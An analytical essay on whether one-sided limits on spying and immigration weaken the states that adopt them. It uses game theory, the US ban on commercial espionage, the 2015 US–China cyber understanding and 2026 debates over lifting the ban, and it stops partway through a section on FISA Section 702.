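# Limits on spying and immigration that rival states do not share, and what they mean for international cooperation

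## The argument and its premises

A one-sided limit is a restriction that a state places on its own intelligence agencies, or on the number of migrants it admits, without a matching commitment from other states. The United States, for example, forbids its agencies to steal foreign business secrets to benefit American companies. It also caps the number of new H-1B visas (its main temporary work visa for graduates in skilled occupations) available to most employers each year. Neither rule binds China or Russia. A rival, meaning a state that competes with another for military, technological or economic power, can keep stealing secrets for its own companies and can hire the engineers whom the American cap shuts out.

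A common strategic argument concludes that such limits are a mistake. Its best-known slogan, "unilateral disarmament", comes from arms control, where the fear is that a state will scrap its missiles while its enemy keeps its own. On 17 January 2014 President Barack Obama gave a speech to calm concern about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The Jerusalem Post used a form of the slogan in its headline, *US will not 'unilaterally disarm' its spy network, Obama says* (2014).

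In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A domestic limit binds only the state that adopts it.
2. The limit costs that state some capability, such as intelligence it would have collected or workers it would have gained.
3. Rivals do not follow with limits of their own.
4. The rival therefore gains in relative terms, even if nothing about the rival has changed.
5. A limit that leaves a rival relatively stronger defeats its purpose.

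Conclusion: one-sided limits weaken the states that adopt them, and common rules on spying or migration are out of reach.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Lawyers can settle whether a domestic limit binds anyone else. Whether the limit disadvantages the country that adopts it, and whether rivals follow, are factual questions whose answers vary by case, and the relative gain can be worked out from those answers. The claim about purpose looks the weakest. A parliament that forbids its spies to read citizens' mail mainly wants to protect citizens from the state, and a rival's gain abroad does not undo that protection. The claim holds for limits meant to increase security or power, or where the loss abroad outweighs the benefit at home. The conclusion about common rules is also stronger than the premises support, since a government that won't copy a limit when it gets nothing in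 return may still accept one as part of a deal.

### What domestic law and treaties reach

A legislature can decide what its own agencies may collect and whom its own border officers may admit, but it cannot bind another state's ministries. A state or bloc with a large market comes closest to having such power when it attaches conditions to market access, because a foreign government may change its practice so that its companies can meet those conditions.

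Treaties reach further than domestic law, but they bind only states that consent to them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which sets the rules for other treaties, provides in Article 26 that a treaty binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from citing its domestic law to justify a breach, so a government that had promised other states to give up some form of spying could not use a new statute to excuse breaking that promise. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent.

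A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty only if it becomes custom, which requires that states in general follow it and regard it as law. State practice weighs against a customary ban on espionage. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), which Obama issued on the day of his speech, opens by stating that the United States, "like other nations", has gathered intelligence throughout its history. This is evidence of what states do and does not settle what the law permits, but it is hard to establish a customary ban on a practice that governments admit to in official documents.

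No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and none fixes how many migrants a state must admit. There are narrower rules, such as the European Union's treaties, which let citizens of one member state live and work in another, and the 1951 Refugee Convention, which forbids states to return refugees to a country where they face persecution but doesn't set a number to admit. The legal premise therefore holds for most of what the argument covers, because no general rule binds a state's rivals to the limits it sets on its own spying or admissions.

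### Why restraint alone loses in a single round

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that would all prefer peace can still end up arming against each other. No authority stands above them to enforce a bargain, and many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In one of his examples, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid another state's coast or cut off its colonies. Surveillance has the same double use, because an agency that can pick up warning of an attack can also read a rival's negotiating instructions.

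Suppose two states each choose, at the same time, whether to use a practice such as tapping the other's communications. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the value of a surveillance programme on such a scale.

| | Rival abstains | Rival uses the practice |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | 0 |
| State uses the practice | 4 | 1 |

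If the rival abstains, a state gets 4 by using the practice and 3 by abstaining. If the rival uses it, the state gets 1 by using it too and 0 by abstaining. Each state does better by using the practice whatever the other does, so both use it and get 1 each, although both would have had 3 if neither had used it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. If both states are using the practice and one adopts a one-sided limit, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 and its rival's rises from 1 to 4. This is a simplified form of the strategic argument, and it is correct for a single round with these payoffs.

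Officials reasoned like this long before anyone drew such tables. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. On balance, he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this strongly biased the analysis. Yet Nicholson's own account of the case where both build implies that building nothing would have been just as safe and a good deal cheaper. People who argue against one-sided limits can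 make the same mistake if they compare lone restraint with mutual use and leave out mutual restraint, the cell of the table where both states get 3.

### What changes when the states meet again

States usually deal with each other more than once. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that self-interested players can come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no authority over them. They can do so through reciprocity, with each player answering restraint with restraint and a breach with a breach. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, explained that reciprocity is so important between states because they have no common government, so whatever produces cooperation among them has to be consistent with sovereignty and self-help.

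How much patience does this take? Let both states in the example agree to abstain, and let each resolve to use the practice forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Let k be the detection lag, the number of rounds between a breach and its discovery. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (4 − 3d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

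d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a cheat gains per round before discovery, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls when successful cheating gives way to mutual use. d must be at least 0.33 if the other side notices after one round, and at least 0.76 if it takes four.

With one round per year, a state that values next year at 0.9 of this year would keep the agreement even with a detection lag of ten years. But raising the reward for cheating from 4 to 5 cuts the longest tolerable lag to six years. A government that expects to lose office soon may also value next year at far less than 0.9. At 0.5, with the original payoffs, the longest tolerable lag is one year.

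In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) also proves an exact condition for the case where each breach is detected only with some probability. The gain from cheating for one round, multiplied by (1 − d), must not exceed the product of d, the probability of detection, and the surplus of mutual restraint over mutual use. In the example, the gain is 1 and the surplus is 2, so certain detection again requires d ≥ 1/3, and a one-in-four chance per round requires d ≥ 2/3. That chance means an average wait of four rounds, but it deters better than a fixed lag of four rounds, which required d ≥ 0.76, because a cheat who faces random detection can never count on the first few rounds being safe.

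The same proof shows that if the other states cannot push a cheating state below what it gets when everyone uses the practice, no scheme of retaliation based on public information can sustain permanent restraint once the condition fails. Outside sanctions might sustain it, but Dasdan's result does not cover them. Nor does it cover false alarms, which matter for espionage because a government may blame the wrong state for an intrusion.

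Jervis suggested two practical remedies, both of which change quantities in this condition. Inspection gives earlier warning of a breach. Breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones reduces what a state can win by cheating once. He also stressed the 0 in the table, the payoff to a state that abstains while its rival does not. States that can survive being cheated do not have to act out of fear. They can wait to see what the other side does, so they can risk abstaining first.

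Whether going first helps bring about an agreement depends on the kind of reciprocity involved. Keohane's article in *International Organization* (1986) distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which the accounting is looser and the partner may be a whole group of states. Under specific reciprocity, a one-sided limit looks like a wasted bargaining chip because the state gets nothing in return. Under diffuse reciprocity, it can count as a contribution that others feel some obligation to match. Jervis gives another reason to go first, which is that if a rival would cooperate when it expected cooperation in return, a state can improve the odds by showing that it intends to cooperate. This reasoning fails against a rival that wants to exploit the opening, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind of rival a state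 faces.

### Relative gains and hard bargaining

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. But governments that expect a war or a long contest for influence also have reason to care about relative gains, which are changes in their position compared with a rival's. Suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5, successful cheating is still worth 4, and mutual use is worth 0.5. The weight that states must place on the future to sustain restraint rises from 0.33 to 0.71, even when the other side notices a breach after one round. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual restraint and mutual use are both worth 0, and no weight on the future is enough to sustain an agreement. The strength of the strategic argument depends heavily on how close two states are to that extreme.

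Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably causes them to compete for the means to security. If he is right, the United States and China will seldom both restrain their military intelligence, no matter how good the inspections are. His claim is much less relevant to matters such as visas for accountants.

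Scholars of international relations long argued over whether cheating or relative gains was the greater obstacle to cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added a third obstacle, which is that states must first agree on terms and they want different ones. In his account, patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes each side more willing to hold out for better terms, since it expects to live with them for a long time. Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce, and a ban on interception would be lopsided because the state that intercepts best would give up the most. Fearon's reasoning also implies that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect cheating to go unnoticed, so the absence of talks on espionage is weak evidence about whether states would refuse a ban that they could verify.

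### When the practice hurts its user

This argument assumes that using the practice benefits the state that uses it. Suppose instead that the practice harms its user at home, lowering its payoff by 2, because officials abuse it or because citizens and customers lose trust. A state that uses it while its rival abstains then gets 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival uses it too, the state gets −1, less than the 0 from abstaining alone. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and it needs no treaty or inspectors. With these payoffs, any harm at home above 1 gives the same result.

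Jervis made a related point, that an arms race hurts a state more when it has pressing needs at home. He also argued that even successful exploitation can set off unwelcome changes inside the state that commits it. In the same issue of *International Organization*, Joanne Gowa objected that Axelrod's framework understates what goes on inside states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same reversal for AI when a state's expected loss from an uncontrolled system is high enough.

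The reversal leaves an awkward case, in which the home cost falls on only one of the two states, say a democracy with a free press and large technology exporters. If the democracy abstains and its rival does not, the democracy gets 0 and the rival gets 4. If both use the practice, the democracy gets −1 and the rival gets 1. Abstaining therefore gives the democracy a better payoff but widens the gap from 2 to 4. Its government will keep the limit if it looks at its own payoff and drop it if it looks only at the gap. Many disputes over one-sided limits are about this choice, which no further fact about the rival's behaviour will settle.

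A moderate home cost may also change nothing. Dasdan gives an example with two unequal players. One prefers restraint as long as its rival shows restraint too, but the rival gains by cheating whatever the first player does. The only stable outcome is still that both use the practice. To change that, the cost has to be high enough to make restraint worthwhile even against a rival that keeps using the practice.

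### Why spying and migration differ

When a state gives up a form of surveillance, it loses information and its rival's secrets become safer, but the rival's own ability to intercept communications doesn't change. Refusing a migrant can also strengthen the rival, because the same person may go to work there. Suppose an engineer adds 1 to the strength of whichever country employs her. If the United States turns her away and she stays at home in a third country, the American position against China is worse by 1 than if it had admitted her. If she takes a job in China, it is worse by 2. If she moves to Canada, an ally, the loss against China is at most 1, and some of her work may still benefit American firms. The migration version of the argument therefore depends on displacement, the movement of people to another country after one country restricts them, and on where they go.

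Changes in immigration policy are also easier to detect than spying. Employers, applicants and foreign consulates notice a change in visa rules within weeks, while a secret interception programme can run for years before someone leaks it. Given the condition above, states should find it easier to keep promises about admissions than about spying.

It is less clear what states would promise each other on immigration. Mutual restraint is worth 3 in the table because each side's use of the practice harms the other. But two states that both turn engineers away spare each other very little harm, and each goes without the engineers. The incentives are reversed for asylum. Governments often treat asylum seekers as a burden, so a state that refuses them shifts the burden to its neighbours, and those neighbours want an agreement that sets a minimum every state must admit.

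## The American ban on spying for companies

American officials turned down proposals to spy for companies several times before any president published a rule against it. In the early 1970s, as Japanese carmakers were winning customers from Detroit, the Nixon administration considered passing intelligence to the American manufacturers. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, rejected the plan as "inappropriate". David S. Cohen, who was deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) under Obama and Biden and wants the ban lifted, recounts the episode in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

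Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Jimmy Carter, asked his staff whether the agency should steal secrets for American firms. They resisted and, by his later account, "did not see helping business as being part of their mission". He raised the idea again publicly after the Cold War, when Washington worried more about Japanese competition than about the Soviet army. Baker (2025), in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, quotes his question: "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?"

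The agencies were short of work and had some reason to agree with him. Robert Gates, the CIA director, said in April 1992 that nearly 40 percent of the new demands on American intelligence were economic. Yet he had also insisted that the CIA would "not do commercial spying", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One CIA officer told Gates that he would give his life for his country, "but not for a company". In the summer of 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked a group of executives and intelligence experts whether the agencies should share secrets with business. The group split, the Cato Institute reported, though most liked the idea of economic espionage in general.

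In 1996 a nonpartisan commission on American intelligence asked for better economic reporting but "strongly" endorsed existing policies against secretly collecting foreign firms' proprietary information to help American ones. The same year the CIA told the Senate that many foreign governments, including those of China, Russia, France and Israel, did collect such information to help their own firms. Pierre Marion, who headed French intelligence in the early 1980s, acknowledged that President François Mitterrand had ordered his service to steal the secrets of American technology companies. American restraint was therefore one-sided from the start, and some of the states that did not share it were allies.

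In 1996, Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, which made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) reports that suspicion of France was an early motive. The Act does not stop American spies from stealing foreign secrets, because it exempts lawful activity by US government agencies, as The Diplomat (2015) pointed out. Executive policy restrains those agencies, and a president can change it without Congress.

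### What the rule forbids

Obama put the policy into Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), on signals intelligence, which he issued with his speech of 17 January 2014. Seven months earlier, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had begun leaking documents, some of which purported to show that the agency spied on foreign businesses. PPD-28 let agencies collect foreign companies' private information and trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. It forbade collecting this information to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially".

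Whether spying breaks the rule depends on its purpose, whoever the target is. Suppose the NSA intercepts a Chinese chipmaker's production plans. It may report them to the White House, and the Commerce Department may use the report to decide which machines that chipmaker can no longer buy. This is allowed even if American chipmakers profit from the resulting export ban. The NSA would break the rule if it collected the same plans so that an American chipmaker could copy the process or undercut the price.

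Agencies may also legally spy on foreign companies to catch them paying bribes or evading sanctions, even when the victims are those companies' American competitors. They may share intelligence with the private sector for any purpose except competitive advantage. An article from the CIA describes a grey area in which the government gives a defence contractor intelligence it needs to develop a weapon. The article counts this as national security, on the grounds that the contractor already has the contract and therefore the profit.

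Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, thinks a rule this narrow gives the United States little moral standing. He is probably right, but the narrowness also means that the government gives up hardly any information it wants for itself. The loss falls on American companies, which miss out on any benefit they could have gained from the stolen secrets. The ban that opponents call unilateral disarmament limits the distribution of secrets much more than their collection.

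PPD-28 also covered only signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications and data. It did not apply to a CIA officer who pays an engineer for blueprints. The refusal to do that kind of spying for companies is based on the older policies that the 1996 commission endorsed.

### The understanding of September 2015

Obama then tried to get other states to accept the same limit. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, with hacking American companies. The targets included the reactor builder Westinghouse and the solar manufacturer SolarWorld. The stolen material included SolarWorld's confidential communications with its lawyers about a trade dispute. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from such thefts.

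President Xi Jinping visited Washington the following month, and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Later that year the G20, a group of large economies, condemned cyberespionage "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Britain, and possibly Germany, obtained similar understandings from China.

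The G20 phrase closely follows the wording of PPD-28. That one-sided limit had given Obama a text to offer other states. He could ask them to sign it because American agencies already worked under it, and doing so required nothing new of the United States. But the understanding provided for no inspections or penalties, and it covered only hacking. It did not cover an employee who walked out of an American laboratory with files on a thumb drive.

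### Whether Chinese hacking fell

The best-known count comes from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, an American security firm that investigated break-ins. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and found 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Active compromises fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. The Washington think tank ITIF repeats this figure in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* but still calls the 2015 understanding naive.

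FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced their understanding, so the understanding cannot have started it. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in about the first three weeks after the announcement. All seven were CrowdStrike customers, so the report is little guide to the total number of attempts, but it shows that the pledge did not stop them immediately.

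The fall may have had other causes. Its timing fits the indictments of May 2014, which showed Chinese commanders that American investigators could name individual officers. The threat of sanctions came a year later, so it explains the pledge better than the decline. Xi was also bringing the army under tighter control. Baker suspects that PLA generals had been selling stolen secrets to Chinese companies and that their hackers ended up working for the highest bidder. On this account, Xi looked into the hacking because the Americans complained so loudly, found corruption, and moved the work to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Baker says he may be wrong. The army's formal reorganisation came only at the end of 2015, so it can explain at most the later part of the drop.

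Better concealment is harder to rule out, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that Chinese hackers might be getting stealthier, and later American charges gave his warning some support. In 2018 prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security over a campaign that ran from 2006 to 2018. In 2021 they charged personnel of the ministry's Hainan branch over another that ran from 2011 to 2018. Both campaigns continued through the supposed lull, and the second set of charges came nearly six years after the understanding, which gives some idea of how long detection can take.

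Two long campaigns don't rule out a large fall in the total. In February 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence told Congress that Chinese cyber activity remained well below its level before September 2015. Baker's claim that there is no evidence of any retreat in Chinese economic espionage is therefore too strong, at least for those years. The army's noisy, high-volume hacking probably did decline, more because of American pressure and Chinese politics than because of the text of a pledge. The Ministry of State Security probably kept stealing, but more quietly.

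The improvement did not last. The Council on Foreign Relations described commercial hacking as a point of contention again "after a three-year hiatus", as security firms reported new attacks and Trump administration officials said China was ignoring the understanding. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) listed China under the heading "Persistent Cyber Activities". That year, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith declared the attempt to build a norm a failure.

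### The renewed ban and the CIA's statement of 2026

President Joe Biden renewed the ban in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. The order mainly set privacy safeguards for foreigners, but it also forbids signals intelligence agencies from collecting "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" to give American companies a competitive advantage. A memorandum issued the same day revoked most of Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), including its commercial clause, so the ban has since rested on the order.

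The order is also part of an arrangement that allows personal data to flow from the European Union to the United States, and some lawyers conclude that a president could no longer drop the commercial clause without upsetting that arrangement. Baker disagrees. In his reading, European law required the United States to state its legitimate purposes for surveillance but did not require this prohibition. He guesses that the Biden administration included the clause to make things harder for a later president who wanted a different policy.

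The public record shows no formal removal of the ban by the Trump administration as of autumn 2026, though it may have done so secretly. On 29 October, Guancha (观察者网), in *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that the administration had not revoked the ban, though the report cited the 2014 directive rather than the order that had replaced the relevant clause. In an essay that month, Cohen asked the government to "formally lift its existing prohibition". On 6 December, Rascoe (2026), in *Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage*, was still asking him on American public radio whether his proposal had become more urgent.

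Meanwhile, the CIA had started to talk about Chinese companies differently. On 8 September 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that competition with China was unlike anything the country had faced and that the agency needed different intelligence targets, MeriTalk reported. He said the United States was engaging in a broader range of espionage against China. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove its relevance* (2026), a hostile source that agrees with the other accounts, paraphrased him as reasoning that because the competition is economic, information held by Chinese companies in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for the CIA. The New York Times called the remarks "rare".

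The remarks were rare because officials seldom discuss targets in public. They do not contradict the ban, which has never stopped the American government from spying on foreign companies for its own use. Cohen also reads them as leaving the ban in place, though they seem to him a step towards the policy he wants. An earlier remark came closer to describing what the ban forbids. In May 2025 Ellis said the CIA's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies to keep "a decisive technological advantage" in fields such as AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). Even this help could be lawful. The CIA could warn a company about a spy on its staff, or tell officials which exports to block. It would break the policy if it stole a Chinese battery recipe for an American manufacturer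 to use, but Ellis did not say it was doing so.

China's government saw no such distinction. On 11 September its Ministry of Commerce expressed "grave concerns" and said Ellis had "ripped off the fig leaf" from American spying, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of breaking international rules on trade and intellectual property, and of double standards, since the United States had long complained about theft by its trading partners. It demanded an end to all espionage against China and threatened measures under the Counter-Espionage Law. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the row raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders.

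Phoenix (凤凰网) used the opening in *三问美国情报头子* (2026). It listed the American accusations of that summer, including a joint report by several intelligence agencies that Chinese AI firms were stealing trade secrets on a large scale, and said that Washington had never produced solid evidence for any of them. That is false as a general claim, because American courts have convicted people of economic espionage for China on detailed evidence. But the commentary shows how little credit the ban earned abroad. An American official could have answered that the United States does not pass what it steals to its companies, but the difference may not matter much to a Chinese company that has had its designs stolen.

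### What theft costs its victims

Kao and Tadepalli offer the most careful estimate of the damage to American firms. They collected 164 publicly known incidents from 1995 to 2024, 80 percent of which benefited China, and followed the targeted companies' accounts before and after each theft. Within five years, revenue and research spending were both about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the effects lasted up to a decade.

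The study also looked at failed attempts, because companies that attract thieves may differ from other companies. In one case, the FBI arrested a technical director at the paint maker Valspar before he could take its trade secrets to a new employer in Shanghai. Companies that were targeted but lost nothing showed no comparable decline, which is good evidence that the theft itself did the harm. But the sample mixes state operations with private crime (the Valspar director's new employer was a Japanese company), and it contains only thefts that became public, which may well be the worst ones.

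A political scientist writing for American University (2025) cites much larger estimates, of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In June 2026 David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House committee on China that a campaign of theft, combined with foreign investment, had turned China into an economic superpower. Shedd (2026) points to growth from a 1.3 trillion dollar economy in 2001 to one of nearly 21 trillion in 2025, but these figures can't show how much of the growth came from theft. Both parties agree that the theft happened. At the same hearing the committee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, called it "undisputed" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Others at the hearing warned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

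None of these figures measures the cost of the ban. American companies lose secrets because Chinese agencies and their helpers steal them, and that would continue if the CIA started stealing too. In July 2026, former officials told another House committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The obvious remedy is better counterintelligence, which the ban has never restricted.

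The same confusion surrounds a case from December 2026. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, broadly confirmed that Chinese intelligence had ties to a businesswoman suspected of stealing secrets from Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). The case prompted Rascoe's question to Cohen about urgency. If the suspicion is correct, the case strongly supports guarding Nvidia. It supports American theft from Chinese firms only if fear of losing China's own secrets would make Chinese agencies stop, and nobody has shown that it would.

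The ban costs American companies whatever they would have gained from stolen Chinese secrets, and the evidence on how much thieves gain is mixed. Kao and Tadepalli find that American exports in targeted sectors fell by 40 percent over ten years, but they see no sign that China's share of world exports rose as a result. Global exports in those sectors fell by 10 percent, so theft seems to have destroyed more than it transferred. Kao and Tadepalli trust these figures less than the ones for individual firms, because Chinese exports grew even in sectors where the theft had failed. They also cite research that found East Germany kept pace with West German industry through espionage during the Cold War.

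A country that is behind in an industry has more to copy. China now leads in drones and solar panels, among other industries, so American firms could learn most from spying in those industries and least in fields where they are still ahead. Officials who care mainly about relative gains might see the damage to the victim as reason enough to spy.

### The case for lifting it

Baker begins with economic policy. The United States once refused to favour particular industries, but it now protects and subsidises chips, electric cars and batteries because China targeted them. Commercial espionage is the one part of China's industrial strategy that Washington has not copied. In China, some two dozen universities receive stolen technology and obtain Chinese patents on it, which then go to Chinese companies. Baker sees no reason to withhold intelligence from an industry whose survival matters enough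 to justify subsidies.

He also denies that the ban reflects any international norm, arguing that no other country has renounced the practice. His example is a British law that treats the country's "economic well-being" as a legitimate aim of intelligence. The example is weak because the American rule also allows economic intelligence for policymakers, and the phrase doesn't show that Britain hands secrets to its companies. The accusations against France and Israel are better evidence for his claim.

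Cohen agrees that the ban used to make sense. The government kept out of private markets, and secretly helping selected firms would have distorted them. Most technology that mattered for national security came from government-sponsored work, and the United States led in many fields, so it had more to lose than to gain if commercial spying became respectable. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* he argues that private companies now produce the breakthroughs in AI, chips and quantum science, and that China is contesting or erasing the American lead. By abstaining, he says, the United States has "tilted the playing field against itself". In October he discussed the proposal with the presenter Mary Louise Kelly on American public radio, in an interview titled *Why should the CIA should spy on companies abroad?* (Ermyas, Kelly and McNamee, 2026).

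Both men would put conditions on spying for companies. Cohen would have the United States do it only against adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only with designated frontier industries. Baker would start with sectors that China has targeted. The companies would need security clearances, audited computer security and limits on foreign investors.

These conditions reduce the benefit. Baker says that the best machines for making chips come from the Netherlands and that the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan. Cohen's rule would therefore keep the chip industry's most valuable secrets off limits, because friendly countries own them. Baker also expects the first customers to be defence contractors, but agencies can already give them intelligence for weapons work.

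Baker raises a practical difficulty that other supporters of the idea tend to skip, which is that spies rarely know which secrets matter. Before the first war against Iraq, the agencies produced many reports on the country's leaders and army, but when a general about to send heavy tanks into the desert asked how deep the sand was, nobody knew. A chip company would have just as many questions of that kind, so intelligence officers would have to spend months in its laboratories and boardrooms to learn what to steal. Some of the secrets would be public by the time they reached the company. Baker still thinks the experiment is worth trying, with care.

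### The case for keeping it

Lawyers at the intelligence agencies have asked since at least the early 1990s which companies would get the secrets. If the CIA obtained a Chinese battery recipe and gave it to one American carmaker, it would harm that company's American competitors. If it gave the recipe to all of them, the secret would probably leak and no company would gain much on the others. Some companies have foreign shareholders or a chief executive who isn't American, and some have security so poor that sharing would expose the source. Baker dismisses the objection as bureaucratic caution but concedes that lobbying would inevitably influence who got what. His comparison with subsidies is only partly apt, because Congress votes on subsidies in public and journalists can look up who received them, while there would be no public record of who received secret intelligence.

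The same problem leads to corruption, which Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, called the most obvious flaw in Cohen's plan, according to Guancha. An officer who knows what a company might pay for a secret could be tempted to sell it. If Baker is right about the PLA's generals, China has already run into this problem and had to take the work away from its army.

Chase also asked who would still apply for patents in a country whose government was famous for stealing technology and passing it to other firms. Patent offices routinely publish applications, so his worry applies better to what companies tell regulators in confidence, such as the manufacturing details of a new drug. A foreign drugmaker might hesitate to file those details in Washington if the US government had a programme for helping the company's American competitors, even if the programme officially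 covered only Chinese targets.

Retaliation is a weaker objection than it seems, because China already steals for its companies. But China could retaliate in other ways. American firms have employees in China who are subject to its Counter-Espionage Law, and if the CIA gave those firms intelligence, Chinese investigators would have a reason to treat the employees as CIA collectors. In late October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets from foreign entities. Allies might also respond, and Baker presents his narrow list of sectors partly as a way to ease their fears for their own companies.

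The oldest strategic argument for the ban is that the United States has more secrets to lose than anyone else. Baker answers that this gives other countries as good a reason to refuse a universal rule as it gives Americans to want one. He adds that the American lead in secrets shrinks every year. He's right that having more secrets does not justify restraint that other countries don't reciprocate. A one-sided ban protects American secrets only if it changes what others do, and the change after 2015 was partial, brief and mostly due to other causes.

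The stock of secrets still matters if a new agreement is possible, because permission to spy for companies would give American negotiators a bargaining chip. Advocates of lifting the ban seldom make this argument, though it has some merit. But in 2015 Obama got a promise from China without that chip, by using indictments and a threat of sanctions. The promise failed because Chinese agencies could break it for years before anyone proved it in public, and American theft from Chinese firms would not shorten that delay. Lifting the ban would also leave American diplomats asking China to stop something that the United States had just declared legitimate.

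## American limits on surveillance that touches citizens

The ban on commercial espionage mainly protects foreign companies, but other American limits protect Americans from their own government. Congress spent much of 2026 fighting over one of these limits, in a dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under Section 702, agencies collected foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate court order for each person, including messages they exchanged with Americans. The main dispute was whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) should need a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans' messages.

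### How Section 702 worked

FISA, which Congress passed in 1978, ordinarily requires the government to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which dropped this requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes the procedure that replaced it.

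Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification setting out how agencies would choose targets, handle any information about Americans, and search what they had collected. The court, which never saw a list of targets' names, could demand changes or approve the certification for up to a year.

The agencies then picked the targets. Each had to be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believed to be abroad, and the purpose had to be foreign intelligence, which covers far more than terrorism. A Chinese ministry official who used an American email account could qualify because he knew about his government's plans. The agency would send the email provider a directive to hand over his messages. The provider could challenge the directive before the court, but if it lost and still refused, the court could hold it in contempt.

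Suppose this official writes to an engineer in Ohio, and she replies. The agency receives both messages, although it could not have targeted her under Section 702. American officials call this incidental collection. Her reply is stored with everything else the agency collects, and an FBI agent can later search for her name and read it. The agent needs internal FBI approval but no warrant.

Critics see that last step as a way around the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Defenders answer that the government collected the messages lawfully, so looking at them again is not a new search.

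### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 always had an expiry date, so Congress had to vote on it again every few years. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant rule in a 212–212 tie, and Congress extended the law for two years. When that time ran out, members of both parties again refused a renewal without a warrant rule. They accepted a ten-day extension after a standoff in the middle of the night, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a message to supporters of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A second short extension moved the expiry date to 12 June.

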